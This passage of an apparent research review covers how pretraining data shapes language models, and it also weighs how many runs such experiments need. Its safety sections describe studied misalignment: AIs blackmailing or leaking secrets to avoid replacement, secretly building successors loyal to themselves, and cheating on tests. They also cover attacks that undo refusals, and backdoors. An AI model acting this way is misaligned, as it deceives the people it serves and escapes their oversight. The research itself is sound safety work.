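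The researchers also analysed public checkpoints of larger models, the OLMo 2 family, and found the phases in the same order. They had added no comparison sentences to these models' training data, so test format can't explain the results. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models never got past choosing by position. The 13-billion-parameter model began to choose by area after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. The researchers also gave the largest model 18 kinds of question, covering nine comparisons in both directions. At its earliest public checkpoint, the frequency of names was the main influence on its answers to 15 of them. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or lower value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the early choices were not a sign of partial knowledge. This part of the study is correlational,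 so it doesn't show that the frequency of names in the data causes the phases in large models.

### Warming up on brackets

Some data that contain no facts or language may still help a model. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on sequences generated by simple algorithms. One kind is balanced brackets, such as "( [ ] )", where predicting a closing bracket requires tracking which opening brackets have not yet been closed.

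They first tried this with tiny two-layer models. After the warm-up, they trained each model on a recall task in which the prompt lists 30 markers, each followed by a value, and the model must give the value for one of them. Models without a warm-up reached about 10% accuracy, while models that had started with brackets reached 98%, averaged over ten seeds. Shuffling the warm-up sequences, which kept the same symbols but destroyed the pattern, removed the benefit.

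Training on brackets apparently made recall much easier to learn. It did not teach recall completely, since the models still needed training on the recall task. Both groups learned the test's format from that training, not from the brackets. Every model got a fixed amount of practice, so the result doesn't show whether the models not trained on brackets would have caught up with more.

Jiang and colleagues also reduced the data needed for ordinary pretraining by first training models on other algorithmic tasks, such as sorting numbers or deleting repeated ones. After a warm-up of 2.1 million tokens on these tasks, a model needed 55% as much web text to reach the same loss as the control. Models needed 67% as much code and, after a longer warm-up, 86% as much mathematics. The benefits continued in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

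Other researchers had proposed that brackets help by acting as a grammatical prior: nested brackets resemble nested clauses, so they prepare a model to learn grammar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, September 2026) tested this explanation with models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters. Some models were first trained for 500 steps on a version of the bracket task in which different kinds of bracket can overlap, and then on at least 21 billion tokens. As a control, other models spent the first 500 steps on ordinary text.

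The experiment covered three model sizes and four mixtures of training data. Warming up on brackets improved the average score on ten general benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations, while the placebo models stayed close to models with no warm-up. With 3 billion parameters and a corpus of mostly web text, the warmed-up model averaged 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, and the ordinary model reached 62.0 only after 84 billion. This is consistent with faster learning, but the ordinary model was still 1.2 points behind at 100 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would ever catch up. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain fell to 0.6 points. Most of these comparisons used one run of each kind.

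The results gave little support to the grammatical explanation. On a standard test of grammatical judgements, only one of the 12 combinations improved by more than the normal fluctuation between checkpoints. On a test of repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text, all 12 improved, seven of them by more than that fluctuation. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the warm-up helps models find information far back in the text. This fits the tiny models' success at recall, but not every result. In the longest run on one web corpus, the general score was 1.6 points higher with the warm-up, even though the model did slightly worse on the noun lists.

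The two studies also got opposite results on one task, deleting repeated numbers. It was among the most useful warm-ups for Jiang and colleagues, but in the later study it reduced the average benchmark score by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that it fails because a model only has to know whether a number has appeared, not where. That can't be the whole explanation, since the task helped in the earlier study. The amount of warm-up data may matter more. At the later study's batch size, 500 steps would come to about a billion tokens, hundreds of times as many as the few million in the earlier study, and Jiang and colleagues had already found that a longer warm-up was not always better.

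### Stating a rule and showing its limits

The wording of the training data can also determine whether a model can apply what it has learned. People who know that airplanes are fast don't expect one with a broken engine to be fast. *LECAT* tested this flexibility in its experiments with invented categories. Besides the valins, who are poor, the researchers invented pezzdens, which are fast, and they inserted a text about one of the two categories once in every 100 training samples. Some models got only plain statements of the rule, some only descriptions of individual members, some only exceptions, and some only situations that strengthen or weaken the rule. Others got a mixture of all four.

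The test compares the probability the model gives the typical feature after different openings. For airplanes, "fast" should be most probable after "airplanes with strong engines are", followed by "airplanes are", "red airplanes are" and "airplanes with broken engines are", and least probable after "slow airplanes are". For each neighbouring pair in this order, the researchers recorded how often the model ranked the two correctly.

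Plain repetition taught the basic rule best, but the model learned to reproduce the sentence without learning when it applies. In 90% of checks, adding an irrelevant detail such as a colour did not make the feature more probable than in the plain statement. But adding a situation that should strengthen the rule raised the probability in only 3%. Training on strengthening and weakening situations raised that 3% to 62%, but lowered the 90% for irrelevant details to 35%. Models trained only on exceptions nearly lost the basic rule, at 17%.

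The mixture had the best overall score, but only 51%, about what a random ranking would get. The average is low partly because every model failed at one comparison. They nearly always gave the feature a lower probability after a weakening situation than after a contradiction like "slow airplanes are", perhaps because the contradiction is closer in form to the basic statement. The differences between particular kinds of text are large enough to be interesting, but they come from two invented categories and a handful of test sentences. The reported uncertainty covers variation between checkpoints, not between seeds.

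Larger models don't seem to acquire this flexibility automatically. The researchers ran the same kind of test on 199 real associations, such as lemons being yellow. In situations meant to strengthen the association, the smallest Pythia model (14 million parameters) responded correctly in 82% of cases, but the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did so in only 50%. They suspect that larger models memorise the plain statement so strongly that more context can't make the feature any more probable.

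## Can training data make a model behave more or less safely?

Training data can change how a model behaves. Swapping pronouns in the data reduced gender bias, and adding a few hundred poisoned documents created backdoors. Several teams have also tested ways to choose data that make a model safer in general. Some tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, while others tried to change its tendencies, which are harder to measure and which post-training may overwrite.

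### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data to test whether the models would lack the knowledge and whether someone could easily restore it. The second question matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Post-training can teach such a model to refuse dangerous questions, but a few hundred steps of further training usually undo that.

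The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. A model can score fairly well with little knowledge of biology, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so they made two stricter versions. For one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the other, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together, and took the most probable answer as its choice.

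On the version without visible options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered scores on the other version, but less than circuit breaking did, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. On subjects other than biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

Filtering resisted attempts to restore the knowledge much better than post-training did. The researchers trained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to the threats. They estimated that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing post-training safeguards. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. A likely reason is that post-training hides knowledge the model still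 has, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from the beginning. However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 processors, so someone with more data and computing power might succeed.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the right abstract, the filtered models answered well, so a search tool could restore much of the knowledge that filtering removed. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with the right abstract in the prompt.

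The team also mixed false information about the same topics into the midtraining data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. False statements shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that text that sounds like biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions. Even the stricter tests may therefore partly measure skill at guessing.

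The unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable either. The researchers had trained it only until it got 50% of the original questions right, barely more than it would have got by picking the longest answer. A stronger model might work out things from the permitted text that the filtered model could not.

### Unsafe answers from safe text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Beyond Safe Data* by training 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens of entirely synthetic text describing which drugs cause which effects. A statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counted as safe, because patients need to know about side effects. The reverse, telling someone who wants to cause heart failure to use drug B, counted as unsafe.

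After post-training, all the models refused direct requests for unsafe information. The researchers then attacked them in two ways, by writing the first word of the answer for the model and by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Models that had never read an unsafe statement still gave unsafe answers 31% of the time under the first attack and 43% under the second. It was apparently enough that they had read that drug B causes heart failure and had learned from safe examples how to go from an effect back to a drug.

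Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. Rewriting the unsafe statements as warnings worked less well than deleting them. The researchers' own method, which inserts a short safety verdict after each stretch of training text, gave the best results. It cut unsafe answers to 8% and 2% without lowering accuracy on safe questions. The researchers designed both the artificial world and the method that does best in it, but the failure of narrow filtering doesn't depend on their method. In this world a single safe fact is enough to infer the unsafe one, whereas most dangerous projects require many facts. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered very broadly, which may have prevented this kind of inference.

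### When should safety data enter pretraining?

A developer can also keep harmful subjects in the corpus but change how the text treats them. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger and turned the worst ones into dialogues where an assistant refuses a request. In some runs they also scattered a special marker through harmful text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced these data at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Each model trained only on safe text before these data were introduced.

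The base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful requests. A model that never reads about harm may never learn to avoid it. This finding is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' results, because a model can be willing to help with something it knows little about.

The best time to introduce the safety data depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, models were safest when they started on the data after 20% or 60% of training, both before and after instruction tuning. The researchers also tried a search method that develops ten continuations at once and drops the half most likely to lead to the harm marker. With this method, introducing the data at the beginning of training usually worked best, probably because the model had more time to learn what the marker means. But when the researchers added text optimised to break the model's safeguards,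 the search method worked better if the data was introduced after 20% or 60% of training.

Models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it in total. Sam and colleagues argue that the amount alone can't explain the results, because safety did not rise steadily with it. But the same pattern would appear if a moderate amount were best. Separating timing from amount would require giving every model the same number of safety documents, packed more densely into the runs that start late, and Glarou and Jaggi's experiment showed that this spacing can matter too. The reported spread also appears to come from sampling each model's answers five times, not from training it five times, so small differences between starting times may be due to chance.

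### Does writing about AI shape how AI behaves?

Training corpora contain a lot of text about AI, from film plots about murderous robots to research on how AI systems might deceive people. A model acting as an AI assistant might behave like the AI systems described in this text. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment when the behaviour is harmful. Misaligned behaviour goes against what developers and users want, for instance by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

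One experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The first was trained on ordinary data, and the second on data with most text about AI filtered out. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In the third model's synthetic documents, AIs in difficult situations chose a misaligned action, while in the fourth's they considered such an action but chose an aligned one. The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers and film plots.

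The test had 4,174 multiple-choice questions, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. The score was the share of questions on which the model picked the misaligned action. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated matching documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

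The researchers also trained models that received the synthetic documents only late in training. Some received 500 million tokens of them during midtraining, the last 9% of base-model training. Others received the same amount after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of earlier data. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training. The figures for after post-training are from prompts that did not tell the model to be a good assistant.

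| Training data | Matched questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Matched questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned examples in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned examples after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
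| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned examples in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned examples after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

The clearest comparison is between the two models trained on synthetic documents after midtraining. They started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same number of synthetic tokens, in similar kinds of document about similar situations. The main difference was what the AIs in the documents chose to do, so neither extra training nor the subject of AI alone can explain the gap between 74% and 1%.

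The smaller differences are much less certain. The published error bars, mostly one or two percentage points, measure how much the score varies when each question is asked in eight formats (four layouts, each with the options in both orders). The researchers trained each model only once, so the error bars don't show how much the score would change with a new seed. The rise from 45% to 51% with misaligned examples throughout training could therefore be chance, especially as the score on textbook questions stayed at 40%. Aligned examples lowered the score no matter when in training the researchers added them, and also lowered it with filtered data, so one lucky run can't explain that result.

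The ordinary model's score of 45% is also hard to interpret. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50%. The ordinary model favoured one position more strongly than the other models did, so part of its score may reflect confusion instead of a tendency towards misaligned actions.

The filtering result also does not show that removing negative portrayals of AI caused the drop from 45% to 31%. The filter flagged 9.3% of pretraining documents, including many on technical subjects such as neural networks. The drop could have come from removing any of this text, or from the repeated documents that replaced it.

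Post-training narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Surprisingly, the model trained with misaligned examples throughout ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Sam and colleagues' finding that safe text alone gave the least safe base model fits this explanation. But when the misaligned examples came late, the models remained worse than the ordinary one after post-training, so the explanation would have to apply only to early exposure.

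The documents probably worked partly because they resembled the test. Even the textbook questions had the same format and dealt with the same kinds of risk. Two collections of stories, one of which added friendly AI companions to classic novels, worked much less well. Stories contain less about AI behaviour per token, and training on examples of everyday kindness may not affect a model's decisions about deception or power. Models trained on the aligned synthetic documents also did slightly worse on general ability, scoring 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests after post-training.

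### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy of the pretrained model on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, or about 340 million tokens. It trained a second copy on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect.

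On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the model trained on aligned examples did best and the one trained on misaligned examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The pattern did not appear in other tests. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents had similar scores on five of seven chat tests. Of the other two, the model trained on aligned documents did better in a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both models did at least as well as the third on every chat test. OpenAI also ran agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task by taking actions. In these tests, the models had chances to break rules secretly or to cheat on coding problems that could not be solved honestly.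 The three models' average scores on the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made AI safety more salient to the model, so it was more likely to recognise situations in which an AI could go wrong. Reinforcement learning might then have taught it good behaviour more efficiently, whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour. This would explain why even misaligned documents seemed to help in chat. But the third model trained on no extra documents, so 340 million tokens of synthetic text on any subject might have had the same effect. Training a model on synthetic documents about an unrelated subject would have tested this. The documents might also have made the models better at noticing that they were being tested, but OpenAI did not measure this.

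The comparison between aligned and misaligned documents is better controlled, because the two models got equal amounts of text about the same subject. In that comparison, how the AIs in the documents behaved had little consistent effect on the models' chat or agentic behaviour, at least in this model after this post-training.

The two studies agree about questions that resemble the documents. Tice and colleagues ran no agentic tests because their models were not capable enough, so their findings could be correct without extending to agentic tasks. The studies also differed in too many other ways to identify one cause of their different results. Tice and colleagues used smaller models, mixed the documents with ordinary text, and included safety examples but no reinforcement learning in post-training. OpenAI trained its models on the documents alone, used reinforcement learning but no safety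 examples, and had the models reason before they answered.

The team that made the documents was more hopeful about OpenAI's results. It noted that the effect on similar questions had lasted through heavy reinforcement learning, and that scores had improved on some of the agentic tests. It had made the documents in about three days to answer a narrow question, and expected better ones to have more effect. But it agreed that salience probably accounted for most of the benefit, and that descriptions of good behaviour may not transfer easily to agentic tasks.

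### Teaching the reasons before the examples

Documents might have more influence if they explain examples that the model is later trained on. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using documents about a model spec, a developer's statement of how its models should behave.

In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. Before the fine-tuning, they trained one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American culture. After identical fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper things in areas such as art and transport, while the second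 took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

The fine-tuning can't explain this difference, because it was the same for both models. Training on documents in general can't explain it either, because both models were trained on documents. The researchers also gave some models the documents and general conversations but not the conversations about cheese. These models showed the intended values less strongly, so the documents had their full effect only in combination with the cheese conversations. The researchers repeated the training with four seeds.

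A later experiment applied the method to a more serious problem. A model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking secrets. The midtraining documents discussed a spec about self-preservation, and the fine-tuning used short conversations in which an assistant follows the spec. For comparison, other models skipped midtraining and were fine-tuned on conversations that included the assistant's written reasoning.

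| Model | Harmful actions at the start | After fine-tuning with reasoning | After documents and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on the documents alone also did much worse than the combination. Together, these controls show that neither stage alone produced the full effect. They can't show whether the content of the documents mattered, or whether midtraining on any documents would have prepared the models just as well. A more direct comparison used three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added many detailed subrules. Models trained on either of the longer specs behaved better than models trained on the bare rules, even with equal amounts of training text, so the content must have made some difference.

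However, the spec dealt with the same temptation as the test, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. The advantage may also shrink with more post-training. Given enough fine-tuning examples with written reasoning, Qwen3-32B behaved almost perfectly without the documents, although that comparison used only one seed.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar benefits for Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which plays the same role as a model spec, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This training cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models with better recall of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, but that could partly be because they had trained on more documents.

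The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas in OpenAI's study the content of the documents made little difference afterwards except on similar questions. The two results are compatible, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour while OpenAI's rewarded success on technical problems. Anthropic's control model was not trained on the documents, so the comparison doesn't rule out that extra training of any kind would have helped. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the stories' particular themes mattered, such as keeping calm in difficult conversations, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

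### When later examples disagree

In real post-training, some examples are likely to conflict with what a developer intended. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of such conflicts using an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher can follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the least work, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models with 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters on documents about one kind of dispatcher or the other. To rule out an effect of extra training alone, they trained control models on the same number of tokens of unrelated text.

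Next, they fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both principles lead to the same choice. They then tested the largest model on cases where the principles lead to different choices. If it had trained on documents about the charter, it followed the charter 90% of the time. If it had trained on documents about saving money, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The results match those of the cheese experiment, which used a different setting and a much smaller model.

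The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite principle. The model trained on the charter now followed it only 13% of the time, even though the charter documents and the text mixed with them totalled 190 million tokens. The model trained to save money chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The other 98% of examples fitted both principles equally well, so only the replacements showed which principle to follow, and they all contradicted the documents. A small, consistent error in post-training data could therefore cancel the effect of a large set of documents.

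Such an error might also be hard to notice. In conversation, the changed model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

Another experiment tested whether documents can teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. The fine-tuning examples illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses. For the other two, the largest model chose correctly 53% of the time after training on the charter documents, compared with 19% for its control. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Some documents contained examples of AIs following these two clauses, and when the researchers replaced those examples with general descriptions, the benefit shrank in both models. Part of what looked like generalisation therefore came from demonstrations in the documents.

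The type of post-training also mattered. The researchers transferred the effect of the charter documents to a 26-billion-parameter assistant. After fine-tuning on examples that fitted both principles, it followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. In a version with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

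These experiments mostly used one seed per condition and a simple invented task. Baines and colleagues followed published methods, and Anthropic or OpenAI may have better ones. But the team found similar limits with an invented programming language. After fine-tuning on some of its rules, the models followed the undemonstrated rules less often. The team also cites a related result from *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026), where documents helped in several settings but had weaker effects when a model had to resist pressure or faced conflict after fine-tuning.

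Most of the disagreement between these studies makes sense if documents about AI give a model default behaviour that later training can easily strengthen or replace. Later training supported the documents in the two Anthropic studies and rewarded something else in OpenAI's. Baines and colleagues deliberately used later training that contradicted the documents. There is good evidence for such a default, since Tice and colleagues and OpenAI both found that examples of AI behaviour change a model's answers to similar questions, and two other teams found that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

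The evidence that training documents make a model safer in unfamiliar, realistic situations is weaker. It comes mainly from Anthropic's tests of blackmail and similar behaviour, and OpenAI found no such benefit on average in its agentic tests. A more decisive experiment would train copies of one model on aligned, misaligned or unrelated documents, with several seeds for each. It would then put every copy through two kinds of reinforcement learning, one that rewards harmless behaviour and one that rewards only technical success.

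## When do the results hold for larger models and other training recipes?

Many of the experiments on safe behaviour trained one model per condition, and most used models much smaller than today's leading assistants. Repeating them with more random seeds would show whether a result was due to chance, but not whether it would hold for a larger model or a different learning rate.

### Four kinds of validity

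König and colleagues sort these risks into four kinds of validity, a scheme they adapted from the social sciences. Suppose a team adds mathematics text to the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model, and the model's score on a mathematics test rises by 5 points.

The result has statistical validity if the 5 points reliably reflect the average difference between such runs, rather than one lucky seed. It has internal validity if the added text caused the difference. If the team also trained the changed model for longer, the extra training might be responsible. The result has external validity if the effect carries over to the recipe the team cares about, such as one for a 100-billion-parameter model. It has construct validity if the change and the measurement match the question. If the team wanted to improve mathematical reasoning but the text mostly taught the model the format of the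 test, the team has misdescribed a real effect.

Each way of saving compute puts a different kind of validity at risk:

| Cheaper method | Validity most at risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | External | The effect changes with size |
| A cheaper change, such as fine-tuning in place of pretraining | Construct | The cheaper change has a different effect |
| A cheaper outcome, such as part of a test | Construct | The substitute measures something else |
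| Comparing public models | Internal | The models differ in many ways at once |
| Comparing documents within one run | Internal | Interference between the documents |

Comparisons of public models have the most problems. Newer models need less compute to reach a given benchmark score, but their architecture may not be the reason, because training data have changed over the same years and increasingly resemble the benchmarks. Some companies also test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Including more model families gives a larger sample, but the result is then an average over training recipes that may respond differently.

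A controlled experiment on small models avoids those problems, and a team can usually do enough small runs to account for random variation between them. Its main weakness is that the results may not hold in other settings, such as larger models, and nobody can check this with small models alone.

### Why a thousand questions are not a thousand runs

A team that trains one model with the added text and one without has only one run of each kind, even if each model answers a thousand questions. An unlucky seed can make a model slightly worse at all of them, so the answers are not independent evidence about the data. Rewording the prompts or sampling several answers measures these two models more precisely, but it doesn't show how much another pair would differ.

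Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two sources of noise. If each run gets a fresh set of test questions, then

variance of a run's score = variance between seeds + variance from the choice of questions

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points between seeds and 1.6 points from drawing 1,000 questions. The combined standard deviation is √(2² + 1.6²), or about 2.6 points. With 10,000 questions it falls to about 2.1, and adding more questions can't bring it below 2. In practice all the runs usually answer the same questions, so the result applies to that particular test, but the sample size is still the number of runs, not the number of questions.

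### How large an effect can a few runs detect?

Let *s* be the standard deviation between seeds and *n* the number of runs in each group. For the usual threshold of p < 0.05 and an 80% chance of detection,

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

Here *s* × √(2/*n*) is the standard error of the difference between the two averages. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors needed to pass the threshold, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to make passing it 80% likely. If *s* is 2 points, three runs per group can detect an effect of about 4.6 points, and eight can detect one of about 2.8 points.

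The formula underestimates the effect needed with small groups because it treats *s* as known. A team that has to estimate *s* from the same three runs per group needs an effect of about 6 points. With eight runs per group, the required effect rises only from 2.8 to about 3.0 points. A small pilot may also underestimate *s*. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with the upper end of the plausible range for the variance made teams much less likely to plan too few runs.

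Using the same seeds in both groups can reduce the minimum detectable effect. If the scores of a changed run and its control run have a correlation of *ρ*, the minimum detectable effect becomes 2.8 × *s* × √(2(1 − *ρ*)/*n*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Pairing works best soon after the change. Speck and Shepard compared their two prose passages at the step where they inserted them, when the weights were still identical within each seed, and could clearly detect a loss difference of only 0.000175 nats. By the end of training, the paired runs had diverged widely. If the correlation has vanished by then, pairing is slightly worse than not pairing, because the team has to estimate the noise from only *n* differences.

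Yamaguchi and colleagues trained two more seeds of their 3-billion-parameter models and compared each model warmed up on brackets with the ordinary model that shared its seed. The warm-up improved results in every category of general benchmark in all three seeds. Its effect on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the ordinary models alone differed by 1.6 points. The improvement in repeating earlier text appeared in only two of the three seeds, so the team bases that finding on its consistency across combinations of warm-up task and data mixture. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate how much such paired differences vary. Most pretraining experiments have fewer seeds than that in total.

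Showing that a change makes no difference takes even more runs. Researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Knopov and Shvai reanalysed a comparison of two methods for training an image model, with two runs each. The methods' scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the margin was 0.01. The experiment had only about a 3% chance of showing that the methods were equivalent. Even if they were exactly equal, it would have needed 12 runs of each to have an 80% chance.

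### How much do training runs differ?

A standard deviation of 2 points is realistic but towards the high end. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 25 corpora, with three seeds each. For some corpora, the standard deviation across seeds was up to 2 points on most tasks.

Some differences are clearly larger than this noise. *ReScraper* (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models on two differently cleaned web corpora, with five seeds for each. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of just under 0.004, and the worst run on the first corpus scored higher than the best run on the second. By the formula above, five runs per group could detect a difference of about 0.007.

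van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the Pythia suite to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most runs of the same size reached similar accuracy. But two of the ten largest models had sudden spikes in their training loss and ended up clearly worse than the rest. A team that picked three of those ten at random would have a 53% chance of including at least one of them.

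Models with similar scores can also give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on individual questions from two science tests. It settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A researcher should therefore expect a changed model to get many questions wrong that the original got right, even if the change had no effect. Scores on CrowS-Pairs, the bias test that fluctuated during training in the original Pythia pronoun experiment, also varied a lot between seeds.

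In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to estimate noise without repeating runs. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied most across these models also tended to fluctuate most over the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). A team with one run can therefore use its last few checkpoints to identify noisy benchmarks. Those checkpoints can't replace repeated runs, because they share a seed and nearly all of their training, so if the run is an outlier, they will all be outliers too.

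### Skills that only some runs learn

The formula for the minimum detectable effect assumes that scores cluster around a single average. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that scores for some skills form two clusters instead. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, some runs learned to handle the longer numbers and others failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could easily have seen a sudden jump.

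The training data can change this share too. In another experiment, the team took a 500-million-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, some models still scored near 0%, while the rest scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every model scored around 25% or higher. The experiment continued training a partly reset model rather than running full pretraining, but it shows that changing the data can change the probability that a model learns something.

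Averages are misleading when models' scores fall into separate clusters. When Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial English sentences, most of the six-layer models learned the grammatical rule for forming questions and scored 100%, while some learned a rule based on word order and scored 0%, so the average describes none of them. The two clusters remained when loss was measured instead of accuracy, so they are not just a side effect of marking answers right or wrong.

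If half of all runs learn a skill regardless of the data, an experiment with one run on changed data and one control run will show a large but false difference half the time. If a change to the data raises the success rate from 50% to 90%, a team needs roughly 20 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Can small models pick the better corpus?

Developers often choose pretraining data by training small models on each candidate corpus. Magnusson and colleagues built the DataDecide suite to test how often this works. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. Every model got about 100 training tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they checked whether the one that gave the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests at a small size also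 did so at 1 billion parameters.

Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for a developer who has to make many such choices, but about 60 of the 300 predictions were wrong. Some of these were probably near-ties, where the winner at 1 billion parameters depended on the three random seeds used.

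How well small models predicted the results of larger ones depended heavily on the test. They predicted results well on ARC-Easy, but results on the reading test BoolQ were almost unpredictable until the models were close to the target size. For some tasks that small models can't do, it helped to measure the probability they gave to correct solutions instead of their accuracy. On two programming tests, accuracy at small sizes was useless for choosing a corpus, but this probability predicted about 80% of the comparisons between corpora. It did not help with two mathematics tests, and accuracy tended to become the better guide near the target size.

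Heineman and colleagues used the DataDecide models to explain why small models' scores predict the better corpus for a larger model more reliably on some benchmarks than on others. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of scores between corpora by the fluctuation in scores between checkpoints. This ratio accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the predictions were correct, but neither the spread nor the fluctuation was a good guide alone.

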